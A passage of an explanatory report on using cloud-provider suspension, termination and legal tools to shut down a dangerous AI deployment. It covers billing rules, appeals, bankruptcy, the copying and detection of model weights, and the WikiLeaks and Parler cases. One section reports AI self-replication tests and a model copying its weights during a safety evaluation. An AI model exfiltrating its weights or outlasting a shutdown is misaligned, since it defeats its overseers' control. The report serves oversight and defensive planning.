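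A customer whose account was terminated for cause may have a better argument under Article 13, which covers unfair terms that one business imposes on another. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) confirms that Article 13 can apply to cloud contract clauses about access to data. A clause that barred a former customer from retrieving its data might be unfair, but the customer would generally have to show that it grossly departed from good commercial practice. That would be hard to show if the data was a model that had just been attacking people's computers, and much easier if the data was payroll records.

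Article 13 sets no 30-day minimum. For open-ended contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025, it applies only from 12 September 2027. The standard AWS agreement is open-ended, so Article 13 will not protect many long-standing customers until then.

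## Billing disputes, appeals and reinstatement

Until the provider deletes the data, the customer can often get the whole account back, along with any weights still in it. If the problem was an unpaid bill, the customer usually has to do little more than pay it. A customer suspended for breaking the rules has to persuade the provider or, failing that, an arbitrator or a court.

### From a missed payment to suspension

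AWS normally bills monthly. If it cannot charge the customer's usual card, it may charge any other valid payment method on the account, so service may continue even if an official freezes one of a suspect's cards. Once a payment is overdue, AWS can charge 1.5% monthly interest and can suspend the account as soon as it gives notice. The AWS agreement sets no minimum period between the due date and suspension.

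When a card payment for Azure fails, Microsoft emails the customer and shows an alert in the web portal. Microsoft stops charging for the subscription once it reaches the "warned" stage and its resources go offline. If the customer still does not pay, Microsoft ends the service and deletes the data 90 days later, according to Microsoft's *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*.

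Google Cloud may restrict an overdue customer's services before it suspends the billing account. The suspension also stops the customer from using Gemini models through Google's AI Studio, even if the customer has prepaid for that use. An agent that runs elsewhere but relies on Gemini could therefore lose access to its model because of an unpaid bill for unrelated cloud services.

Google publishes no timetable for these steps. In a forum post, *Billing Account Suspended*, a customer who owed $403.81 reported getting a notice that allowed three business days to fix the problem before Google deleted the project. Other customers may get more time.

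### Whether disputing a bill delays suspension

A dispute can delay suspension at Google but apparently not at AWS. The AWS agreement requires customers to pay "without setoff or counterclaim", so they cannot withhold payment even if they believe AWS owes them money. Its payment terms make no exception for disputed bills. A customer that wants to keep its machines running should pay the bill before disputing it.

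Google Cloud's terms of October 2025 do not treat an amount as a late payment if the customer disputes it in good faith before the due date, so Google cannot suspend the customer for not paying it. Google Cloud's list of changes shows no change to this rule up to June 2026, and ConductAtlas recorded none in September.

However, this protection covers only the disputed amount. Customers who pay by card owe the money as soon as Google charges them, so they have little or no time to object. Since September, Google may also suspend customers who use slower payment methods, such as bank transfers, if it reasonably considers them a risk for non-payment. A dispute would not prevent a suspension for that risk or for misuse.

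Microsoft gives customers 30 days' notice before suspending them for non-payment, which allows time to contest the bill, but its instructions for overdue accounts include no rule that pauses the process during a dispute.

Customers in most countries can also ask their bank to reverse an unauthorised card charge. Google reviews the claim and sends the bank its opinion. If Google disputes the claim and the bank agrees, the customer gets no refund but the account stays active. If the bank sides with the customer, Google Cloud treats the refunded amount as an overdue balance, and the customer can lose its machines if it doesn't pay.

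### Charges that continue after closure

Closing an AWS account stops most new charges, but not those for Reserved Instances and Savings Plans, which are commitments to pay for a fixed term in return for lower prices. AWS keeps sending invoices for these until they expire. A developer that had committed to spending $100 an hour, with 200 days left, would still owe

$100 × 24 hours × 200 days = $480,000

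for machines it could no longer use.

Closing an AWS account also does not automatically cancel subscriptions to third-party software bought through AWS Marketplace. The customer has to terminate the instances running the software and then cancel each subscription.

AWS may choose not to bill for the period an account is suspended unless it reinstates the account. A customer should therefore ask what it would owe for that period before requesting reinstatement. When an agreement with Google ends, everything the customer owes is due with the final bill.

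### The two time limits at AWS

AWS lets customers reopen an account within 90 days of closure, but they must pay any outstanding balance in full within the first 30 days. A customer that pays on time can still reopen the account until the 90 days end. If an account closes on 1 March, the customer has until 31 March to pay and until 30 May to reopen it.

The final bill can arrive after the payment deadline. AWS sends it in the month after closure, so the bill for an account closed on 1 March comes in early April. The customer should ask AWS Support for the exact balance straight away. It should also keep the device it uses to confirm logins, because it may need to sign in during the 90 days after closure.

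If AWS closed the account for non-payment, the account has already been suspended for 30 days. If the same payment rule applies, the owner can pay until 60 days after the suspension began. The closure would become permanent on day 120 under AWS's general rule of 90 days after closure, but on day 90 under its instructions on unpaid bills. The weights would therefore stay in storage for another 30 or 60 days after the owner lost the right to recover them. AWS might accept a late payment anyway, so an official should not assume that the risk ends on day 60. An investigator who missed the earlier deadlines could still ask AWS to preserve the data.

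### What comes back

On Azure, a model could return to service without anyone deciding to restart it. Ghildiyal (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, wrote that reactivation can take up to 24 hours after payment and that most resources then resume automatically. If several overdue subscriptions use the same card, the customer must pay for all of them at once to reactivate any of them.

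Google's process has more steps. The customer may have to reopen the billing account, turn billing back on for individual projects and then start each virtual machine. Google Cloud also pauses the export of billing records during a suspension and doesn't add the missing records later, so investigators can't rely on them to tell whether anything was still running.

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
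|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner must do after non-payment | Pay in full, and contact AWS Support if the account has closed | Pay everything overdue on the same card | Pay, reopen the billing account if necessary, and turn billing back on where it is off |
| Time after payment | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | A few hours for some payments, then varies by service |
| What returns automatically | Probably services left in the account | Most resources | Many resources, some after a delay |
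| What needs a manual restart | Not stated | Possibly some services | Virtual machines and temporary network addresses |
| What may be lost | Contents of memory and local disks | Contents of memory and temporary disks | Machines with local solid-state disks, and anything Google has removed |

The customer who owed $403.81 was ready to pay, but reported that the suspension blocked any attempt to add a new card. In *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing*, Odunsi described paying an overdue Google bill in August 2025 and then being unable to find the company's virtual machines. These two complaints do not show how often such problems happen. But since Google may remove machines during a long suspension, customers should keep backups outside the billing account.

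### Appealing a suspension for misuse

Paying does not lift a suspension for breaking the rules. At Google, the project's owner has to fix the problem and submit an appeal through the web console. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* says a member of staff will reply within two business days. In its newer guidance on abuse warnings, Google promises a decision but doesn't say when, so two business days is the best available estimate, not a guarantee. An appeal submitted on a Friday evening might get no answer until Tuesday.

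Google Cloud asks for the cause of the problem, the steps taken to fix it, the billing account number, whether someone broke into the project and whether the behaviour was intentional. If an AI agent did something that nobody at the company wanted, the company may honestly answer that it was unintentional, but that gives Google little reason to believe the agent won't do it again. A better appeal would include the agent's logs and explain what now prevents a repeat.

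Google uses algorithms to find abusive projects and admits that they occasionally flag legitimate work. Customers can appeal these mistakes, but a business that is offline for two working days may already have lost a lot of money.

### Going to court

A customer whose appeal fails may have to start arbitration, depending on its contract. Customers of AWS's main US company must first send a letter describing their claim. Under AWS's terms, an arbitrator can grant the same relief as a court, including an order to restore an account. Google Cloud's terms send most disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, and expressly allow either side to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

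An injunction can delay or reverse a cut-off before a court decides who is right. US judges generally consider whether the customer is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the provider, and whether an injunction would serve the public interest. In 2021, a judge refused to order AWS to restore Parler. A customer running a dangerous AI system would find it particularly hard to show that an injunction served the public interest if the provider had kept good evidence of the danger.

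Filing a lawsuit is sometimes enough to get service restored. On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's services, and employees could not reach their work email or company data, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara said it had fully paid for its licences, as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara sued.

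Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction, and the court issued notice of the case on 28 July. WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) reported that Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing.

News reports disagree about how long Nayara was cut off. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cited sources who told Reuters that the services stopped on the previous Tuesday, probably 22 July, which would mean an outage of eight days. ThePrint dated the cut-off to Monday 28 July, which would mean two days. Eight days is more likely, since Nayara was already in court on the 28th and must have needed time to prepare.

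Nayara withdrew its petition, with permission to return if the problem recurred, according to Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025). The court never ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop the service, although Nayara said that the court had decided in its favour. Microsoft was also talking to the EU about continuing the service, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason Microsoft restored it.

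WorldECR noted that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut Nayara off. An official who relies on one country's sanctions to stop an AI system in another should expect a similar challenge, and should have separate evidence that the system is dangerous.

### When the customer is bankrupt

When a customer files for bankruptcy in the United States, section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code imposes an "automatic stay", which halts most attempts to collect earlier debts or take control of the company's property. The stay takes effect on filing, without a judge's order. The company's rights under its cloud contract are generally part of that property, so a provider that suspended the account the next day over last month's bill would probably violate the stay unless the bankruptcy court had given permission.

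Section 365 also generally prevents a provider from ending a continuing contract just because the customer is insolvent or bankrupt, even if the contract allows it. The AWS agreement still lists bankruptcy as a reason to suspend an account, but AWS probably could not rely on that clause alone once a US case had begun. Google Cloud removed termination for insolvency from its standard terms in October 2025. The customer must still pay for what it uses after filing, and it must make up the missed payments, or show that it soon will, to keep the contract permanently.

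Bankruptcy does not revive a contract that the provider validly terminated before the filing. The law is less clear if the provider had only suspended the account. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that merely keeping property taken before a bankruptcy does not violate the automatic stay's ban on exercising control over it. The court left open whether refusing to return property until the owner pays could violate another part of the stay. Keeping an account suspended over an old bill is quite similar to such a refusal.

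The stay does not stop a government from using its police and regulatory powers, such as those that protect public safety, although the government cannot use this exception to collect a money judgment. An order to shut down an AI system that was endangering people would very likely qualify. The exception applies only to governments, so a cloud provider acting on its own could not use it.

A provider could still argue that it was suspending the account because the AI was attacking other companies, not because of the bankruptcy or the debt. This argument is good under section 365 but less certain under the automatic stay, which also protects the customer's property. If there is time, the provider should first get a government order or the court's permission. In an emergency, suspending the account and keeping all the data would be much easier to defend than closing the account.

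The model's weights may be the most valuable thing a bankrupt developer owns, and its creditors may want to sell them. Deleting them on the provider's normal schedule could destroy the creditors' property, so the provider should ask the court first. Keeping the weights preserves evidence for a regulator, but a buyer may want to put the model back into service. The regulator should therefore raise any safety objections before the court approves a sale.

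### Why an unpaid bill is a weak reason for a lasting shutdown

An unpaid bill lets a provider shut down an AI system without proving anything about the AI, but providers design non-payment suspensions to end when the customer pays. A company that can afford to run a large model can probably pay with another card, and the suspension may then end within a day, even if nobody has fixed the model. If the customer paid within the 30 days allowed, AWS could also no longer terminate the contract for non-payment.

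A provider that considers the system dangerous should say so in the suspension notice and cite the contract's security or misuse terms. If it has already suspended the account over an unpaid bill, it should add a second suspension on those grounds before the customer pays. Google, for example, can suspend a project for misuse while its billing account is suspended for non-payment, and paying resolves only the billing problem. Official requests should also state that payment alone must not restore the system.

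Easy reversal helps when the provider is wrong. Most customers with a declined card are not running anything dangerous, and a hospital whose card has expired should not have to prove its software is safe before using it again. A provider can also act sooner on uncertain evidence if it can undo the decision. But a quick reversal doesn't undo all the harm. After Google restored Railway's account, Railway's machines took three hours to begin recovering.

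In a suspected AI incident, a non-payment suspension is therefore useful mainly because it gives the provider time to investigate. The provider can stop the machines if the bill is already overdue, but the suspension may last only until the customer pays with another card.

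## Model weights copied outside the provider, and service resumed elsewhere

A provider that permanently closes an account can delete or lock the copies of the weights on its own systems, but not copies on the customer's hardware, at another cloud company or on a stranger's disk. In the example deployment, closing the main account lets the provider delete or lock twelve of the fourteen copies. The thirteenth is in the customer's second account, which the provider can also close once somebody finds it. The provider cannot reach the last copy, which is on a server the customer owns.

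A copy of the weights outside the provider may not be an immediate danger, because weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto suitable machines. An owner that loses its GPUs but keeps a copy can restore the service once it has replacement machines. How soon that happens depends mostly on how hard the machines are to replace.

### Published, backed-up and stolen copies

Nobody can recall published weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI put its flagship model on Hugging Face in November for anyone to run independently. A customer who loses a cloud account can download it again. Hugging Face could take the page down, voluntarily or under a court order, and Moonshot AI could sue somebody who broke its licence, but neither would affect the copies that other people already have. Going after the person misusing the model is more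 realistic, since other hosts can refuse that person's business and police can investigate if the use was criminal.

Termination may still remove whatever the customer added to a public model. Developers often save the results of extra training in a separate file, called an adapter, that works only with the original weights. An adapter can be a hundred times smaller than the model, so it is easy to back up. Investigators who search only for terabyte-sized files will miss it.

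Authorised backups are easier to deal with because somebody knows where they are. The owner can delete them, a court can order the owner to delete them or hand them over, and police with a warrant can seize a server. If the backup is at another cloud company, that company can suspend the account under its own contract. These measures are likely to work if the owner cooperates or is in the same country as the court, but less likely if the backup is in a country whose courts don't recognise the order. Where a developer has licensed its weights to another firm, its right to demand deletion depends on the licence, and a developer that never asked for that right may have to negotiate for it during an emergency.

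If somebody has stolen the weights, the developer first has to find them. US law then offers fairly strong remedies. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can ask a federal court for an injunction and, in extraordinary circumstances, for an order to seize the stolen material before the holder hears about the case. These remedies work against a known person at a known American address, but are much less useful against an anonymous thief abroad, where the developer depends on foreign police. Another cloud company would probably suspend a thief quickly once somebody told it which account to look at, since running stolen software breaches most providers' terms.

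A thief can also publish the weights, which are then as hard to recall as those of any other published model. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA models for anyone to download, about a week after Meta had begun offering them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. A developer that discovers a theft therefore has good reason to go to court or the police before the copy spreads.

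### How long a transfer takes and what it costs

A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits. If a connection carries 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and nothing else is using it, the example model's weights take

8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

At 1 Gbit/s the same transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Real transfers are often slower because the disks at either end cannot keep up or other traffic shares the line.

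The leading open-weight models of 2026 are somewhat larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) calculated that the model would take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter or 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

AWS's list price for sending data from its main US regions to the internet has long been $0.09 per gigabyte for the first 10 TB a month, with discounts for larger volumes. The table uses that price throughout.

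| Weights | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | Cost at $0.09 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | $90 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | $126 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | $140 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours | 75 minutes | $504 |

Some specialist GPU clouds charge nothing for outgoing data. From 12 January 2027, the EU Data Act will stop cloud companies from charging customers to move their data to another provider. Data transfer charges can matter to a company with a huge archive, but they are trivial beside the cost of training a model, so they are unlikely to stop a customer from moving its weights.

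A day's notice is ample. In 24 hours, a 1 Gbit/s connection can carry

86,400 gigabits ÷ 8 = 10,800 GB, or 10.8 TB,

which is ten copies of the example model with some room to spare. An hour's notice at that speed allows only 0.45 TB, less than half of it. At 10 Gbit/s, even an hour is enough for four copies. Shortening the notice therefore helps only if the connection is slow, whereas locking the storage before sending the notice helps at any speed. Neither has any effect on a backup that the customer made last month.

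### What a copy needs before it runs

The example model needs about 1 TB of GPU memory for the weights, plus working space. One server like those the customer rented is enough. Moonshot AI lists a Dell server with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs as compatible with Kimi K3, which is nearly three times the size of the example model, so a company can buy hardware to run even a model that large from an ordinary computer maker.

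These requirements are somewhat flexible. Storing the weights with fewer bits takes less memory but usually lowers quality somewhat. A model can also run from a server's ordinary memory, but it would be too slow to replace a busy service well. Even so, 问舟 stressed that being able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't mean being able to run it, since a single consumer graphics card is nowhere near enough.

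The owner also needs serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. This is easy for a published model. Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3.1 Pro includes commands for installing vLLM, a free serving program, and starting the model with it. An unpublished model may have an unusual design that public programs don't support. Somebody who has its weights but not the developer's code would have to work out how the model's parts fit together. That would be hard, but a skilled team could probably do it eventually.

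A server with eight large GPUs can draw around 10 kW, about as much as several electric ovens. Nearly all of that becomes heat, so the server belongs in a data centre or a well-equipped server room. It also needs a network connection if the model is to serve users or direct an agent, but not if the model only works on local files.

Closing the main account in the example removes all four GPU servers. If the owner's own server has no large GPUs, this leaves the owner with no capacity to run the model. But the owner still has a copy of the weights, so it can rent another GPU server and resume service at a quarter of the former capacity, perhaps the same day.

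Losing every copy of the weights is much worse for a developer than losing its GPUs, because it would have to train the model again, which can take months and cost many millions of dollars. Removing a model permanently therefore requires finding every copy, but an official who only needs it off this week can concentrate on the machines running it.

### Establishing afterwards whether weights left

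Investigators usually have to combine records of who read the weights with records of what left the network, because neither is enough on its own. Every server reads the whole model from storage at startup, so a complete read of a terabyte is normal. A terabyte of outgoing traffic might be a routine backup of something else.

Storage access logs can show which identity read each file in a bucket, when, and from which network address. At AWS and Google Cloud, customers generally have to turn on logging of individual reads, and some don't because of the cost. Copying from an attached disk is harder to trace because the provider does not normally record what a machine reads from its own disk. The provider does record control-plane commands, and AWS keeps that history for 90 days by default. An investigator who checks within that period can often see whether somebody copied a disk snapshot or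 shared it with another account.

Network records typically list the two addresses in each connection, the time and the number of bytes, but not the contents. They are more useful for a language model than for most services because its normal output is so small. Suppose a busy server produces 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each. In a day it sends out

10,000 × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 GB,

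so it would need more than nine months to produce a terabyte of text. If a server that only answers questions sends out a terabyte in one night, somebody should find out why. The bill is a useful cross-check, since a provider that charges for outgoing data has to measure it.

The best evidence that weights were copied out is a record of file reads that matches an outbound transfer. If an unfamiliar identity read every weight file on Tuesday evening, and about 1 TB went to an unknown address over the next few hours, the weights were very probably copied out. If investigators then find a suspected copy, they can compare its files' digital fingerprints with those of the originals, which will be identical if nobody has changed the files. If somebody has trained the copy further or stored its weights with fewer bits, the fingerprints will differ, and specialists will have to compare the values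 of the weights.

A lack of transfer records proves much less, because the customer may never have turned on logging, or the logs may have expired or been in a bucket that the provider deleted with the account. A customer that trained the model on its own machines may also have kept a copy there, which would leave no cloud record. A provider that reports finding no sign of a transfer should say which records it checked, for which dates, and whether logging was on at the time. If the records are complete for the life of the account and show no transfer, that is decent evidence that the weights did not leave through that account.

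A provider can also be unable or unwilling to look at a customer's data. When Microsoft investigated an Israeli military unit's use of Azure in 2025, it examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages but never opened the customer's files, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message to employees from Microsoft's president. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information Microsoft could not get. Microsoft still found evidence in its own records that Israel's defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands. An investigator looking for stolen weights might likewise have good evidence of how much data a customer stored but little evidence of what it was.

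### Whether AI systems have copied themselves

The owner, a thief or, in principle, the model itself might copy a model's weights. The evidence from 2025 comes mainly from tests. In April of that year, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which breaks self-replication into skills and tests AI agents on each. The best models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Models have become far more capable since then, so those weaknesses are a poor guide to what a model could do at the end of 2026.

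A model that can copy its own weights won't necessarily try to. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 described a few instances in which the model took a fictional opportunity to copy its weights to an outside server. The weights were not real, and Anthropic found the behaviour rare and difficult to provoke. These tests make it reasonable to check for self-copying after a loss of control, but they are not evidence that a model has done it outside a test.

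In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the models were still running on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down its own workloads. That would not have been enough if the weights had also been running somewhere else.

It makes little practical difference to whoever orders the termination whether a person or the model copied the weights. The same logs need checking, and the copy needs GPUs to run elsewhere in either case. But if no person meant to make the copy, it may have no owner who can be asked to delete it.

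### WikiLeaks, 2010

Cloud companies have cut off several well-known services, none of them AI models. The time those services took to return gives some idea of how long a termination keeps a determined customer offline. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, returned the fastest.

WikiLeaks had been on Amazon's rented servers for only a few days. Its usual Swedish host, Bahnhof, had come under attack on Sunday 28 November 2010, just before the site began publishing US diplomatic cables. Associated Press (2010) reported that Amazon's servers stopped responding on Wednesday 1 December and that the site was unavailable for hours. eWeek's *WikiLeaks No Longer on Amazon EC2, Returns to Swedish Hosting Service* (2010) confirmed from public records of internet addresses that the site then moved back to Bahnhof.

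Late on Thursday, US time, WikiLeaks also lost its domain name. EveryDNS, an American company, stopped directing visitors from wikileaks.org to the right server, saying that attacks on the site were endangering its other customers. According to RNZ's *WikiLeaks back online* (2010), a Swiss address was working six hours later. The site was running in Sweden and France, and WikiLeaks had a published list of mirrors, copies of the site hosted by other people. A French minister called for a ban on hosting it in France, but by then a ban in one country could not have taken it offline.

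Amazon's reasons were disputed. DW's *WikiLeaks' online dance* (2010) attributed the refusals by three American companies to pressure from a US senator. AFP's *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010) reported that Amazon denied a government inquiry had prompted its decision, and said that WikiLeaks did not own the documents and could not have carefully edited 250,000 of them to protect innocent people. The termination disrupted WikiLeaks for only hours, because it already had another host and serving documents takes no special hardware.

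### Parler, 2021

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, was offline for about five weeks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began receiving complaints in November 2020 about posts that encouraged violence, and sent Parler 98 examples over several weeks. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS announced that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time the next day. AWS's *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021) includes the notice, in which AWS promised to preserve all of Parler's data and help it move.

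AWS told Congress that April that it had suspended only the services that made the site public and had not terminated the account. The notice had announced broader action. AWS may have narrowed its plan, or it may have described the suspension more mildly afterwards. In either case, AWS left Parler able to retrieve its data, which was reasonable for a social network but would be a serious mistake with a dangerous model.

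Parler sued on the morning of 11 January. It claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to suppress competition, had broken its contract by not allowing 30 days to fix the problem, and had interfered with Parler's business. Judge Barbara Rothstein heard the case on 14 January and refused an injunction a week later. In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), she found the evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight" and noted that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service and so could not have suspended it.

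The contract claim failed because Parler relied on a clause allowing 30 days to fix an ordinary breach and ignored the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend. Parler had not denied breaking the rules. Under AWS's narrower 2026 terms, a customer in Parler's position would have a better argument against immediate termination, but not against immediate suspension.

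Parler also told the court that it faced "extinction". Rothstein accepted that being driven out of business could be irreparable harm, but Parler had admitted that money could compensate for much of its loss. She denied the injunction but did not dismiss the underlying claims. Parler had already been offline for ten days when she ruled.

Parler's chief executive, John Matze, first told users to expect up to a week offline and said that Parler had deliberately avoided depending on Amazon's own technology. TechTarget's *Parler sues AWS, seeks restraining order* (2021) reported that Parler claimed nearly the opposite in its lawsuit against AWS, saying that its apps and website "are written to work with AWS's technology". Matze was reassuring users and Parler was trying to show harm in the lawsuit, so neither statement is a neutral account of how portable the software was.

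Parler was held up by the lack of a willing host, not by its data. According to Computer Weekly's *Cut off from the cloud* (2021), Matze soon told users that the software and everyone's data were ready, but that most companies with enough servers had refused to host the site. *Parler Expects to Return By January's End* (Garmaise, 2021) reported that Parler recovered its data from Amazon on Friday 15 January, so Matze's earlier statement was probably a little optimistic. Full service still took another month to return.

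Parler approached six hosting companies that month, and all of them turned it down, according to *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network* (Rosenblatt, 2021). A Russian-owned web security company then helped it put up a minimal site. Parler came back on 15 February, though some users could not reach it at first, according to *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot* (Los Angeles Times). Its new host was SkySilk, a small California company whose chief executive said he might not agree with everything on Parler but supported its right to operate.

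Matze accused Amazon, Apple and Google of coordinating against Parler. AWS denied any contact with the other two about it. The publicity is enough to explain what happened without coordination, since every hosting company must have heard why Parler needed a new host. That publicity kept Parler offline for much longer than the loss of its AWS servers alone would have.

Many of Parler's posts also survived in a copy that Parler did not control, because outsiders had archived them before the site went down. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Parler is gone for now* argued that without this archive, Amazon's decision might have left a permanent gap in what people know about the app and the riot.

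### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit, 2025

In the third case, the customer reportedly moved its data before the provider acted. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, it said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

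By then the recordings were apparently gone. Informationsstelle Militarisierung's *IDF* (2025), a bulletin from a German group that monitors the military, quotes a later Guardian report in which several sources put the archive at up to 8,000 TB. They said the unit moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions the planned transfer, citing public reporting, but does not confirm it. Davies and Abraham's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (2026) says Microsoft published that summary on 4 June 2026.

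The size of the archive is also uncertain. The Journal, an Irish news site, cited leaked files showing about 11,500 TB in July 2025, mainly in the Netherlands. One of the two figures covers a collection of intercepted calls, and the other may include more of the military's data.

Moving 8,000 TB is a large job but not an implausible one. To finish in a week, the unit would have needed an average speed of

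64,000,000 gigabits ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 106 Gbit/s,

which is well within the reach of a government using a major data centre. At that speed the example model's weights would take 75 seconds. Over the 50 days between the first article and Microsoft's announcement, about 15 Gbit/s would have been enough to move the whole archive.

The newspaper article and the announced review in effect gave the unit 50 days' notice, though Microsoft never formally did so. Microsoft had reason to be careful, because it was investigating a government customer based on a press report. But the delay is another reason to lock a dangerous model's storage before announcing an inquiry.

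The case doesn't show how quickly the unit resumed its work. Stored recordings are of limited use without software to search, translate and analyse them, and Microsoft had also disabled some of the unit's AI services. The unit would have had to replace those services, and no public account establishes whether or when it did.

| | Warning | Data | Time until service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, hosting | None reported | Another host already available | Hours |
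| WikiLeaks, domain name | None reported | Unaffected | About six hours |
| Parler | About a day, after weeks of complaints | Recovered from AWS after five days | About five weeks |
| Israeli military unit | None formally; 50 days after the first press report | Reportedly moved before the cut-off | Unknown |

### How a service that needs GPUs differs

WikiLeaks and Parler could run on ordinary servers, which thousands of companies rent out. A large model needs GPUs with a lot of memory, which far fewer companies have. An AI service should therefore take longer to return, though how much longer depends greatly on the model's size.

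Parler was a bigger customer than many AI deployments. Gruber (2021) quoted a press report that it was paying AWS more than $300,000 a month. At an assumed price of $4 an hour for each GPU, the 32 GPUs in the example deployment would cost

32 × $4 × 730 hours = $93,440 a month,

less than a third of Parler's bill. One server, enough to run the whole model, would cost about $23,000. Plenty of companies could supply that, and few would think the order unusual. If the owner already has the weights and the software, it could be back within a day or two at reduced capacity.

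A developer serving millions of people might need 10,000 GPUs, which at the same price would cost about $29 million a month. Few companies can provide that many at short notice, and those that can will want to know who the customer is and why it suddenly needs them. Moving the weights would still take minutes, but finding the machines, signing a contract and getting everything to work could easily take months. Parler's difficulties suggest that a public accusation would lengthen the delay. A smaller version of the service could return much sooner, so an official should not treat most users' loss of access as proof that the model is off.

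Agent software that calls a model hosted by another company is much closer to the WikiLeaks case. It needs no GPUs of its own, so someone with a copy could restart it elsewhere in minutes, unless the company that runs the model cancels the API key and refuses to issue another.

Parler's experience also suggests that other hosts' knowledge of a termination can matter more than the termination itself. They turned Parler away because its suspension was front-page news. If a provider quietly suspends a customer over a dangerous AI system, the next host has no reason to refuse the order. The provider may be reluctant to warn competitors, since it owes the customer confidentiality and could be sued if it is wrong. A regulator is better placed to warn them. On the day of the suspension, it should tell the main GPU providers who the customer is and what the system did. Waiting until the investigation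 is over would give the owner of a model that runs on one server time to find another host.

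## Checking the result: a worked termination from the first hour to final deletion

Suppose that on Tuesday 12 January 2027, AWS suspends the main account in the example deployment because the customer's model has been breaking into other companies' networks. An official has asked AWS to stop the four servers first, since a suspension alone might leave them running. Nobody asks AWS to preserve the weights, so its usual deadlines apply.

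### The timeline

On Monday 11 January, all four servers are running the model, and there are fourteen complete copies of its weights. Under a court order, AWS copies the audit logs to storage outside the account and lists the ID of every server, disk, snapshot and bucket. This list is needed to check later whether everything has stopped.

AWS stops the servers and suspends the account at 10:00 UTC on Tuesday. If the last server is off by 10:10, the four copies in GPU memory are gone by then. Of the ten that remain, AWS has locked eight and the owner can still use two. If AWS had stopped only the servers in the first region, the model would still be in service at half capacity.

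That afternoon, investigators see in the logs that an account missing from their list read the bucket in December. It is the customer's second account, and AWS suspends it at 16:00. The owner had six hours before then, enough time to copy the weights out of the account, so investigators should check its outgoing traffic.

On Thursday 11 February, day 30, AWS closes both accounts because nobody has reinstated them. The closure doesn't affect the weights. It becomes permanent on day 90, Monday 12 April, or on 12 May if AWS's general rule for closed accounts applies. AWS then starts deleting. An investigator should treat 12 April as the deadline for saving evidence, and an official worried about the model's return should assume that the owner might recover the account until 12 May.

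| Part | 11 January | 12 January, 10:10 | End of 12 January | Day 30 | Day 90 | After final deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four servers | Running | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, deletion due | Deleted |
| GPU memory | In use | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Attached disks | In use | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked, deletion due | Deleted |
| Snapshots | Untouched | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked, deletion due | Deleted |
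| Bucket and its replica | Untouched | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked, deletion due | Deleted |
| Copy in the second account | Untouched | Untouched | Locked | Locked | Locked, deletion due | Deleted |
| Copy on the customer's own server | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Complete copies in existence | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Copies the owner can use | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

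The dates would be quite different at the other two providers. The Azure column uses the rules Microsoft published in 2024, and the last Google date assumes that marking the project for deletion counts as a deletion request.

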